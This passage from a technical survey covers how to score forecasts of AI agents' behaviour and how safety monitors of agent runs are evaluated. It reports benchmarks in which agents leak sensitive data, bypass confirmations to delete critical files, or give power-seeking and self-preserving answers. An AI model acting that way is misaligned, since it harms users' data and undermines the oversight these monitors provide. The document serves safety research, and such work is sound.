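The accuracy figures are based on the assumption that each model, given the real history, errs only at the step where its rollout first departs from the real run. The late forecast has the lowest similarity to the real run, even though it correctly predicts a permanent loss. Edit distance cannot distinguish a missed event from a false alarm, because swapping the forecast and the real run doesn't change the distance.

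The next table covers the other families of scores. "Weakly" means the error changes the score, but no more than a harmless error of the same size would.

| Score | Missed event | False alarm | Wrong timing | Wrong severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action accuracy | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Log loss on recorded history | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Prefix match, edit distance | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
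| Overlap of action sets | No | No | No | Weakly |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, action frequencies | No | No | Weakly | Weakly |
| KL divergence, total variation | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Energy score or Wasserstein distance, with edit distance | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Brier or log score for data loss | Yes | Yes | No | Only with separate outcomes |
| AUPRC for data loss | By rank only | By rank only | No | Only with separate outcomes |

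These entries follow from the definitions and the example. No published study seems to have applied all of these scores to the same forecasts of agents' runs, so nobody knows how often the choice of score would change which behaviour model ranks first. The closest studies compare a few scores each. Several forecast only the risk of harm, so they have no predicted actions for edit distance to compare.

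### Writing the harm as a condition

An evaluator can score a forecast on harm by defining the harm as a condition that a program can check on any run, real or predicted. In the example, the condition is that the agent deletes the file while no valid copy exists elsewhere. The condition has to refer to the state of the files, not just the names of the actions, because a backup action can fail and leave no valid copy.

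Let $T_H$ be the first step at which the condition holds, or infinity if it never does. It is 3 for the real run, 4 for forecast B and infinity for forecast A. With $K$ rollouts from a behaviour model, the forecast probability of harm within $h$ steps is the share of rollouts that meet the condition by then:

$$\hat F(h)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat T_{H,k}\le h\big]$$

A Brier or log score for this probability at the end of the run covers missed events and false alarms. For timing, the evaluator can add up the Brier scores for every horizon up to a maximum $M$:

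$$S_{\text{time}}=\sum_{h=1}^{M}\big(\hat F(h)-\mathbf{1}[T_H\le h]\big)^2$$

This is the CRPS for the time until harm, but it treats all runs that stay safe for $M$ steps alike. It is proper because each term is proper, and lower scores are better. If we score the example's single rollouts with $M=6$, forecast B gets 1, the forecast that is three steps late gets 3, and forecast A, which never predicts the loss, gets 4.

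Edit distance can also take harm into account. Since the algorithm can get around penalties on particular edits, the evaluator can give each whole run a severity $s$ and add the difference between the two severities to the distance:

$$d_{\text{harm}}(\hat\tau,\tau)=d_{\text{edit}}(\hat\tau,\tau)+\lambda\,|s(\hat\tau)-s(\tau)|$$

No choice of edits can avoid the second term. Suppose severity is 0 if the file is safe, 1 if it is in the trash and 2 if it is gone for good. If $\lambda$ is 5, and an extra "read" has a weight of 0.1, the distances are:

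| Forecast | Edit distance | Severity term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (extra "read") | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Loss three steps late | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Verify" left out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trash instead of deletion | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A (backs up first) | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Choosing $\lambda$ means judging how many harmless edits are as bad as one level of severity. The late forecast scores well here because extra reads count for very little, so timing still needs a separate score.

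### A small error at every step

Suppose an agent reads confidential data, and so becomes exposed, with probability 0.05 at each step. Once exposed, it breaks a rule with probability 0.10 at each step, for example by sending the data outside the company. A behaviour model uses the correct value for the first probability but uses 0.02 for the second.

The most likely event at every step is that nothing changes, and both the model and a perfect model predict this. Both are right at about 94% of steps, counting the first 20 or those until the violation if it comes sooner.

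To find the probability of a violation, we can use a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states here are "unexposed", "exposed" and "violated". The last is an absorbing state, which means that a run can't leave it. Each row of the transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the three:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05&0\\0&0.90&0.10\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

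If we raise the matrix to the power $h$, the top right entry is the probability that an unexposed agent commits a violation within $h$ steps. For this agent, that probability is $1-2(0.95)^h+0.9^h$.

| Violation within | Agent | Behaviour model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4% | 1% |
| 10 steps | 15% | 4% |
| 20 steps | 40% | 13% |
| 40 steps | 76% | 34% |

The forecast also overestimates the average time to a violation. The agent takes an average of 20 steps to become exposed and 10 more to break the rule, or 30 in total. The model predicts 20 plus 50, or 70 steps.

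The model's log loss on recorded history is only slightly worse than a perfect model's. Its expected log loss is 0.084 nats higher at each exposed step, but the agent is exposed for only about four of the first 20 steps, so the average difference is about 0.02 nats per step. If we instead score the forecast of a violation within 20 steps, the model's expected log score is 0.92, compared with 0.67 for a perfect model.

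### Risk levels as a Markov chain

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) apply the same calculation to recorded runs. They had Claude Sonnet do 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, 357 runs in total. Twelve rules assign each moment of a run to one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether anyone can undo its actions. A violation occurs when an agent that has read sensitive data does something irreversible over a network.

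One monitor uses a transition matrix for each of four types of task, estimated from 285 runs. It raises an alarm when the matrix gives a high enough probability of a violation in the next few steps. On the other 72 runs, it caught 94.7% of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs.

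The type of task could account for nearly all of this success. The agent committed violations in all 100 communication runs and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every communication and data-handling task, without looking at anything the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). It would also give more warning, because every alarm would come at the start of the run. Detection rate, false-alarm rate and lead time therefore don't show that the Markov chain can tell a risky moment from a safe one within the same type of task.

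Pooling all the tasks into a single chain also makes the mild level look riskier than the critical level. In that chain, an agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that mild states occur mostly in the communication and research tasks, all of which ended in violations. Within each type of task, higher levels mean higher risk.

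Their study also compares next-step accuracy with detection. When the chain used the previous level as well as the current one to predict the next, its accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%, but the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates did not change. In another test, leaving out the sensitivity of the data raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.9%, so choosing inputs by next-step accuracy would have meant dropping it. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept it because it helps to define the harm. Without it, the monitor couldn't distinguish running code on public data from running code with access to passwords.

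### Scoring warnings during a run

The benchmark *PreAct-Bench* (2026) pairs an ethical and an unethical run of each task, so that a monitor can't guess the outcome from the task alone. GPT-5-mini wrote the 1,000 runs, each with 5 to 10 steps, in areas such as academia, politics and cybersecurity. In the unethical runs, the early steps look defensible but prepare for something worse, such as rigging university admissions. The monitor reads only steps before the first openly unethical one and predicts how the run will end.

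The main score is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The benchmark calls this score Prefix Foresight F1 and reports it for different shares of the steps before the openly unethical one. Half the runs are unethical, so a monitor that always warns has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. Two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B, averaged exactly 0.667, so they probably warned almost every time. They still scored higher than gpt-oss-120B, which seldom raised a false alarm but scored 0.455 because it missed many unethical runs.

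Constant warning looks even better by comparison when monitors have less of the run to read. When they were given only the first 40% of those steps, Gemma3-27B's average F1 fell from 0.839 to about 0.26, while Qwen3-0.6B's stayed at about 0.67. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini did much better than both at that point, but GPT-5-mini had written the runs.

The benchmark also scores monitors in other ways, which change their order:

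| Monitor | F1, all steps before the unethical one | Unethical runs missed | Precision if 8% of runs are unethical | Ranked probability score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% | 0.744 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% | 0.404 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 0.796 | 27% | 89% | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.588 | 52% | 88% | 0.251 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62% | 90% | 0.329 |

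Gemma3-27B has the best F1 in the table, but if only 8% of runs were unethical, about two thirds of its alarms would be false. The 8% is the share of malicious requests to chatbots, used here as a rough stand-in. The ranked probability score, which is the CRPS for ordered categories, puts the monitors in almost the opposite order from F1. Here it measures how closely the monitors' ratings match those of human readers on a scale from 0 to 5. A good score therefore means that a monitor is uncertain where people are, not that it gives accurate probabilities of what agents do.

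*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores warnings throughout a run. Its monitor uses a language model's internal activations as the model processes the agent's run. After each step, the monitor estimates the probability that the whole run will turn out unsafe. Training the monitor requires labels only for whole runs, so nobody has to mark which steps were risky.

They introduced two scores. The early detection rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor raises an alarm before the last step. The early area under the prefix curve (EAUPC) is the average AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the run. It shows whether unsafe runs get higher risk estimates than safe ones, whatever the threshold for an alarm. On ATBench, a set of 1,000 runs of tool-using agents, of which about half are unsafe, the results were:

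| Monitor | Accuracy on full runs | Early detection rate | EAUPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted as a judge | 49.5% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Best competing monitor (AgentDoG, Llama version) | 82.5% | 54.5% | 62.9% |
| TRACES, Qwen version | 83.0% | 47.5% | 82.2% |
| TRACES, Llama version | 85.5% | 41.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama version, trained to treat every step of an unsafe run as unsafe | 80.5% | 86.9% | 74.2% |

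Monitors that warn often tend to get higher early detection rates. Qwen3-4B labelled every unsafe run unsafe by the end, but its accuracy and EAUPC were no better than chance, so it must have labelled the safe runs unsafe too. The version in the last row has the highest early detection rate, but only 56.6% of its early alarms were correct, compared with 75.9% for the normal Llama version. Frequent warnings have little effect on EAUPC because it depends only on the order of the risk estimates.

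Neither score measures whether an alarm comes before the harm. In the deletion run, an alarm at step 5 of 6 would count as early, even though the file was deleted two steps before. EAUPC has the same weakness. Li and colleagues round up the number of steps, so the first 40%, 60% and 80% of that run all include the deletion.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a time window for each run, from the first sign of risk to just before the step that makes the harm irreversible. In one example, the environment reports that some files are critical assets, and the agent later bypasses a confirmation and deletes them in bulk. A monitor has to stop the agent within the window and name the correct type of risk. The best of 16 language models, GPT-4o, did so in 40.74% of 1,139 runs. It stopped 31.08% of runs before any sign of risk had appeared and only 0.70% too late. But all the runs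 lead to a hazard, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often monitors would stop a safe run.

Recognising that a run is unsafe is also much easier than finding where it went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave language models complete runs, averaging 24 steps, in which agents had made serious mistakes without any outside attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 at telling safe runs from risky ones, but 36.07 when it also had to locate each risky step and name the exact type of failure. The benchmark accepted any step within three of the right one. That is reasonable for runs of 24 steps, but it would accept any step in the six-step deletion run, where every step is within three of the deletion.

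*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a summary of the rest of a run. It rewards each summary partly for resembling what followed and partly for leading to a correct safety judgement.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* cites the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

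If evaluators judge forecasts only on the cases that ended badly, forecasters score best by predicting disaster every time. Suppose the agent loses the data at random in 10% of runs and the evaluator looks only at those runs. A forecaster that correctly predicts a 10% chance of loss gets a log score of 2.30, while one that always predicts 100% gets a perfect 0. Including the other 90% of runs would make the second forecaster's score infinitely bad.

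*Forecaster's Dilemma* shows the same effect in a simulation where forecasters predict numbers instead of yes-or-no events. One forecaster always gives the best possible prediction, and another adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, their average errors are 0.64 and 2.51. In the 5% of cases with the highest real values, the exaggerating forecaster has the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how grouping forecasts by outcome can make even an accurate forecaster look bad. In the folder example, a forecaster gave the exact risks of data loss, 18% for large folders and 2% for small ones. Yet its forecasts for the runs that lost data averaged only 16.4%, which wrongly suggests that it badly underestimated the danger. Evaluators can avoid this bias by grouping runs by forecast instead, as they do when they check calibration.

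A detection rate has the same problem, because it covers only the runs that ended badly. The false-alarm rate covers the other runs, but an evaluator who reports both still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Giving harm more weight

An evaluator can emphasise harm by multiplying the score of every harmful run by some factor, but this also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the true risk is 10% and harmful runs get nine times the weight in a Brier score. The expected score for a forecast of $p$ is then $0.1\times 9(1-p)^2+0.9p^2$, which is lowest at $p=0.5$, so a forecaster would do best by reporting 50% instead of 10%. As the factor grows, the best report approaches 100%, which is also the best report when only harmful runs are scored.

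*Forecaster's Dilemma* points to weighted proper scores as a remedy. A threshold-weighted score gives more weight to certain questions instead of certain runs. For severity, each question asks whether the damage will reach at least level $k$, and the evaluator scores every question on every run:

$$S=\sum_k w_k\big(\hat P(s\ge k)-\mathbf{1}[s\ge k]\big)^2$$

Each term is a Brier score, so the sum is proper for any positive weights, as long as the evaluator sets them before seeing the results. If severity is a continuous quantity, such as an amount of money, an integral replaces the sum and the result is the threshold-weighted CRPS.

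Suppose an agent moves the file to the trash in 2% of runs and destroys it in 8%, but a forecaster swaps the two figures. The forecaster still correctly predicts that the agent removes the file without a backup in 10% of runs, so a yes-or-no score on that event shows no error. If the score gives a weight of 1 to any removal and 10 to permanent loss, the forecaster's expected score is 0.862, compared with 0.826 for a perfect forecast (lower is better). The time score can also give more weight to harm within the next few steps, if someone could still intervene then.

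For a single yes-or-no event, the evaluator can choose the probability at which a tester would act. If the tester acts on any risk above 5%, a false alarm costs 0.05 and a missed event costs 0.95. Missed events then count 19 times as much, but a forecaster still can't do better than to report the true risk. In the folder example, the average costs are:

| Forecaster | All runs | Only runs that lost data |
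|---|---|---|
| Correct (18% and 2%) | 0.030 | 0.095 |
| Always warns | 0.045 | 0 |
| Never warns | 0.095 | 0.950 |

Always warning ranks above never warning, which fits a tester who cares much more about missed losses. But always warning ranks first only if we leave out the runs that ended well.

An evaluator who uses a weighted score may need more runs to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* cites the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, as a reason to expect tests based on the unweighted log score to be better at detecting such differences.

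### Harms nobody wrote down

All the scores built from harm conditions can detect only harms that somebody thought of in advance. The twelve rules that Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote would not count the loss in the deletion example as a violation, because their rules for violations require network use. Under these rules, irreversibly deleting the only copy of a file is rated elevated if the file is sensitive and mild if it is merely internal. Even a perfect forecast of violations would therefore give no warning of data loss.

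The rules can also produce false alarms. They depend on which tool the agent used but not on what it wrote, so an email sent after the agent reads customer records counts as a violation even if the agent removed all the personal details first.

Broader conditions would catch many harms that nobody listed. For example, the evaluator could check whether the agent irreversibly destroys or discloses anything it didn't create. Many harmless actions would also meet this condition, so people would have to review those runs.

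A monitor that learns from labelled runs, like the one Li and colleagues trained, needs no written conditions. But the labels depend on what each person or model labelling the runs treats as harm. Language models can also react to wording instead of danger. Sun and colleagues found that the smaller models they tested largely lost the ability to intervene in time when neutral words replaced terms that signalled a hazard.

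Evaluators can at least correct an omission later if they store complete rollouts and not just risk estimates. When an unexpected harm comes up, they can write a new condition for it and score the old forecasts again. They have to apply the condition to all the stored runs, because applying it only to the runs in which the harm occurred would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

Log loss can help find such harms because it doesn't need a list of them. An evaluator can sort the recorded steps by the probability the behaviour model gave them and have someone read the least probable ones. Most will be harmless, but a deletion to which the model gave a very low probability would be near the top. This doesn't work for harmful steps to which the model gave a high probability, since their log loss is low however much damage they do.

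## How many runs and which baselines does a trustworthy score need?

None of the scores in the earlier sections has a fixed value that counts as good. An edit similarity of 0.70 may be close to the best achievable for one agent and poor for another. To interpret it, an evaluator needs to know how much the agent's own runs differ from one another and how well a trivial forecast would do. The evaluator also needs enough runs and tasks to be sure the score isn't due to chance.

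### The ceiling: how much real runs differ

Yagubyan's repeated runs show how much the ceiling on prediction scores varies between agents. When GPT-4.1-mini ran the same task twice, its two tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's figure fell to 0.54 on deliberately vague requests, so even a perfect model of Llama, sampled once per run, would score only about 0.54 on them.

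How a run ends also varies between attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that one coding agent would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The five attempts would therefore give mixed results on about 37% of tasks, and no forecaster could reliably predict how a single run on those tasks would end. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an expense task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

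The ceiling also tends to be lowest where agents fail most. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models repeatedly on 200 questions. Accuracy was 82–87% when an agent took at most two different paths in ten runs, compared with 41–65% when it took four or more.

To take this variation into account, an evaluator can divide the average distance between predicted and real runs by the average distance between two real runs of the same task. This ratio is the normalised gap:

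$$G=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,d(\hat\tau,\tau)}{\mathbb{E}\,d(\tau,\tau')}$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is a rollout, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are independent real runs. A perfect forecast has a gap of 1, so a lower gap isn't better. It usually means that the forecast varies too little, an error that the energy score penalises. Suppose again that the agent in the deletion example backs up first in 90% of runs. Two of its runs are 0.060 apart on average in normalised Levenshtein distance. A forecast that never predicts data loss is 0.033 from a real run on average, so its gap is 0.56. The forecast with the right rate of data loss but an extra "read" has a gap of 2.8.

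### The normalised gap in COGENT

*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to evaluate programs that simulate computer users, so the programs are the forecasters and people are the target. The paper reduces every action to one of eight types, such as a click or a text entry, then compares each simulator's actions on 43 Windows tasks with those in 339 successful human runs. Two people doing the same task were 0.344 apart on average.

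| Simulator (all based on GPT-5.4) | Distance to people | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| COGENT, with separate modules for perception, memory and control | 0.511 | 2.02 |
| Ordinary computer-use agent | 0.595 | 2.20 |
| The same agent, told to act like a human user | 0.612 | 2.15 |
| The same instruction, with a vote among five proposed actions | 0.532 | 1.89 |

COGENT has a clearly lower distance to people than the second and third simulators, but no difference in the normalised gap is statistically significant. The voting version has the lowest gap.

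The rankings can differ because Chi and colleagues compute the ratio for each task and then average the ratios, which gives more weight to tasks that people do similarly. Dividing COGENT's average distance by the average distance between people gives only 1.49. If everyone did a task identically, the denominator would be zero, so Chi and colleagues add a millionth to it. A distance of 0.1 on such a task would produce a gap of 100,000. For agents that repeat themselves exactly on easy tasks, dividing one overall average by the other is safer.

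Chi and colleagues also cut the longer sequence to the length of the shorter one before comparing them. COGENT's runs averaged 18.8 actions and people's averaged 30.1, so the comparison typically ignores more than a third of what a person did. In the deletion example, a forecast that stopped after "list, read" would have a distance of 0 without predicting the deletion. Chi and colleagues warn that readers need to see lengths and outcomes alongside the distance.

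Outcomes matter here because COGENT completed only 24 of the 43 tasks, while every human run in the comparison succeeded. But failures don't explain COGENT's whole gap, which was still 1.99 on the 14 tasks that the first three simulators all completed.

### The floor: trivial forecasts

Evaluators should also score a few forecasts that take almost no skill:

- The agent repeats its last action (persistence).
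- The agent takes whichever action was most common in the training runs.
- Every run has the average probability of each ending.
- The agent does what other agents did in the same situation.

Suppose a coding agent uses the shell at 46 of 50 steps. A forecaster that always predicts "shell" is right 92% of the time, so it beats a behaviour model that names the right tool 90% of the time. A persistence baseline, which predicts that each step will use the same tool as the one before, gets only about 84% if the other four steps are scattered through the run, because it is wrong at each of them and again at the step after. The hardest baseline to beat isn't obvious in advance, so evaluators should compute several and fit them only on the training runs.

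Forecasts of rates can also do worse than a baseline. The 3% and 1% forecasts in the folder example scored worse than giving every run the average risk, and the forecasts by Williams and colleagues had a slightly worse log score than persistence.

The last baseline is a model fitted only to other agents. If it predicts 87% of the target agent's actions and the behaviour model predicts 88%, most of the behaviour model's score reflects what any agent would do on those tasks. An evaluator can also score the behaviour model on another agent's runs. If it does equally well there, it probably hasn't learned much that is specific to its target.

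*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) combines the floor and the ceiling in one number, called completeness. In the form given in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), it is the improvement over a naive forecast divided by the largest possible improvement:

$$\kappa=\frac{e_{\text{naive}}-e_{\text{model}}}{e_{\text{naive}}-e_{\text{best}}}$$

In the folder example, the naive forecast of 10% for every run has an expected log score of 0.325, and the correct forecast has 0.285. A forecaster that gives 12% for large folders and 5% for small ones scores 0.298. It achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over the naive forecast, even though its score is far from a perfect 0. The forecaster that gives 3% and 1% has a completeness of −1.3, which means it scores worse than the naive forecast.

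The lowest possible error depends on what the forecaster can see. Without the folder size, no forecaster could achieve an average error below 0.325. For a real agent, the lowest possible error is unknown, so evaluators have to estimate it from repeated runs.

### How many runs

If 300 independent runs contain no violation, the upper limit on the true violation rate is about 1% with 95% confidence. This is because the probability of 300 clean runs at a violation rate of $p$ is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.0099. The limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. An agent that breaks a rule in 0.5% of runs would still complete 300 runs without a violation 22% of the time, so 300 clean runs are weak evidence for choosing between forecasts of 0.5% and 0.01%.

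Telling two rates apart takes many more runs. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed on each side is about

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 1% and 2%, this gives about 2,300 runs on each side. For 0.1% and 0.2%, it gives about 23,500.

Rollouts usually cost much less than real runs, so evaluators can generate enough of them to make the sampling error in the forecast negligible. If the forecast is 1% and the true rate is 2%, they then need only about 1,000 real runs to detect the difference. At the SWE-bench Verified prices in the first section, those runs would cost roughly $1,400 to $1,900.

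Common outcomes also need large samples when the differences are small. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with typical variation, detecting a difference of two percentage points in success rate between two agents takes about nine passes per agent over their 500 tasks. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs per agent. Mehta estimates that evaluations with a single run per task rank models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

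### Why runs of one task are not independent

The formulas for violation rates assume independent runs, but runs of the same task are related, so ten of them give less information than one run of each of ten tasks. If a folder's layout makes the agent likely to delete first, it will do so in many of its runs on that folder. The steps of a single run are related even more closely. A behaviour model that gets the agent's plan wrong at step 5 will often be wrong at the next few steps for the same reason.

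The intraclass correlation measures how much this matters. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for tool-using assistants. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

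The equivalent number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by $1+(T-1)\rho$, where $T$ is the number of runs per task. With correlations in that range, 300 runs, ten on each of 30 tasks, are equivalent to only 38 to 80 independent runs. If none contains a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 4% to 8%, instead of the 1% for 300 independent runs. These figures are rough because the correlations are for correct answers, and those for violations could be quite different.

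According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) showed that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same items. Tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as discarding eight ninths of the data.

For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to add tasks than repeats. With $n$ tasks, the variance of the average score is

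$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

The first term shrinks as the number of tasks, $n$, grows, while the second depends only on the total number of runs, $nT$. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

Estimating the ceiling takes at least two real runs per task, and many more if the evaluator wants a ceiling for each task. Yagubyan split his repeated runs into halves and found a correlation of only 0.66 between the consistency scores from the two halves. Ten runs are also too few to catch rare events, a limitation that *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges in its study of 739 questions. If an agent does something in 5% of its runs on a task, ten runs will miss it 60% of the time.

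#### Resampling whole tasks

To get an interval that respects these links, an evaluator can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. Here each draw takes whole tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, keep all its real runs, rollouts and steps together.
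3. Recompute the entire score, including any pooled frequencies, ceiling or baseline.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two forecasters, the evaluator scores both on the same tasks in each random draw and records the difference between their scores. Chi and colleagues did this with 2,000 draws. The separate distance intervals for COGENT (0.467 to 0.557) and the ordinary agent (0.527 to 0.660) overlap, but the interval for the difference (−0.147 to −0.020) excludes zero. Hard tasks raise the distance for both forecasters, and this shared effect cancels in the difference.

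If several tasks use the same code repository or customer database, the evaluator should resample those groups instead of single tasks. The bootstrap also fails when the data contain no violations, because every resample will contain none either. A cautious alternative is to apply the $3/n$ rule to the number of tasks. For 30 tasks without a violation, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

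### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A product may handle millions of requests, far more than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They use the fact that a request can have a measurable probability of producing harm even if no response to it has yet been harmful. Their method has four steps:

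1. For each of 100 to 1,000 test requests, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's response shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least $\psi$, so that $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, which gives the score of the riskiest request expected among $n$, and convert it back into a probability.

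The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the highest values follow the Gumbel distribution, for which this line is approximately straight.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. The line then predicts 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

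Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, the predicted maximum was within a factor of ten of the real one 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

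They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the paper, reports an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller when no test prompt had made the harmful answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. The errors in those cases were 0.14 and 0.18.

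In another test, the forecasts were about which of two models would find the more dangerous request for the same cost. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer.

The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as later ones. This assumption fails if attackers adapt. The result can also vary a lot between test sets because the method uses only the ten highest scores. The largest deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so forecasts for billions of requests remain unchecked.

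The experiments also cover single responses, not agent runs. To apply the method to the deletion example, a tester would need many runs per folder to estimate the probability of data loss for each of several hundred folders. A behaviour model could supply those probabilities with fewer runs, but its errors would carry over into the extrapolated forecast. Estimating small probabilities from fewer samples may reduce the number of real runs needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a more efficient estimate of each request's risk with extreme value theory to forecast the worst risk among new requests.

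### When the environment changes

Larger samples reduce the uncertainty about familiar tasks, but they don't show what the agent will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far past behaviour can settle this. Their main results rest on these assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect in its environment, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility under that model.
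- Its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every action in the environment where the observer watched it. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent grounded.
- The observer can see the utility the agent is maximising and has data on the results of every action.

Suppose a tester then fixes some condition $z$ in the environment, and the agent knows about the change. If utility is simply good or bad and the agent has no further information, the observer can rule out an action $d^*$ exactly when there is another action $d$ for which

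$$P_d(z,\text{good})+P_{d^*}(z,\text{bad})>1$$

The first term is the probability, in the original environment, that $z$ holds and $d$ turns out well. The second is the probability that $z$ holds and $d^*$ turns out badly. When $z$ didn't hold, the observer can't tell what the agent believes would have happened if $z$ had held. In the worst case, the agent believes $d$ would always have failed in those cases and $d^*$ would always have succeeded.

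Suppose an agent values intact data, and its backup tool works 90% of the time. When the tool works, backing up first always saves the data and deleting first always loses it. If the tester makes the tool work every time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9, or 1.8, so the agent won't delete first. If the tester disables the tool permanently, each term is at most 0.1, so the observer can't rule out either action. When the actions don't affect the condition, the sum can exceed 1 only if the condition already held in more than half of the observed cases.

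Bellot and colleagues give a medical example in which two models of cause and effect fit all the observations of an AI system that chooses treatments. If a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, the first model predicts success rates of 80% for one treatment and 20% for the other. The second model predicts 40% and 80%, so a system using it would choose the other treatment. No amount of data from the original environment would show which model the system uses.

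An observer who knows only that some part of the environment will change, but not how, can't rule out any action, whatever the agent did before. Data from several environments, or knowledge of how causes and effects are connected, can narrow the possibilities. Weaker assumptions leave more actions possible, such as assuming only that the agent's model is approximately right or that its goal correlates with the observed one.

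A behaviour model could therefore score perfectly on familiar tasks and still predict the wrong action in a new environment. Two models with the same perfect score could even predict opposite actions there. The theorem only limits what an observer can guarantee, so forecasts may still often transfer well in practice. Its assumptions also fit some agents poorly. For example, an agent that randomly deletes first in 10% of runs isn't consistently choosing the better action. Bellot and colleagues allow for imperfect choices by requiring a larger difference in utility before ruling anything out.

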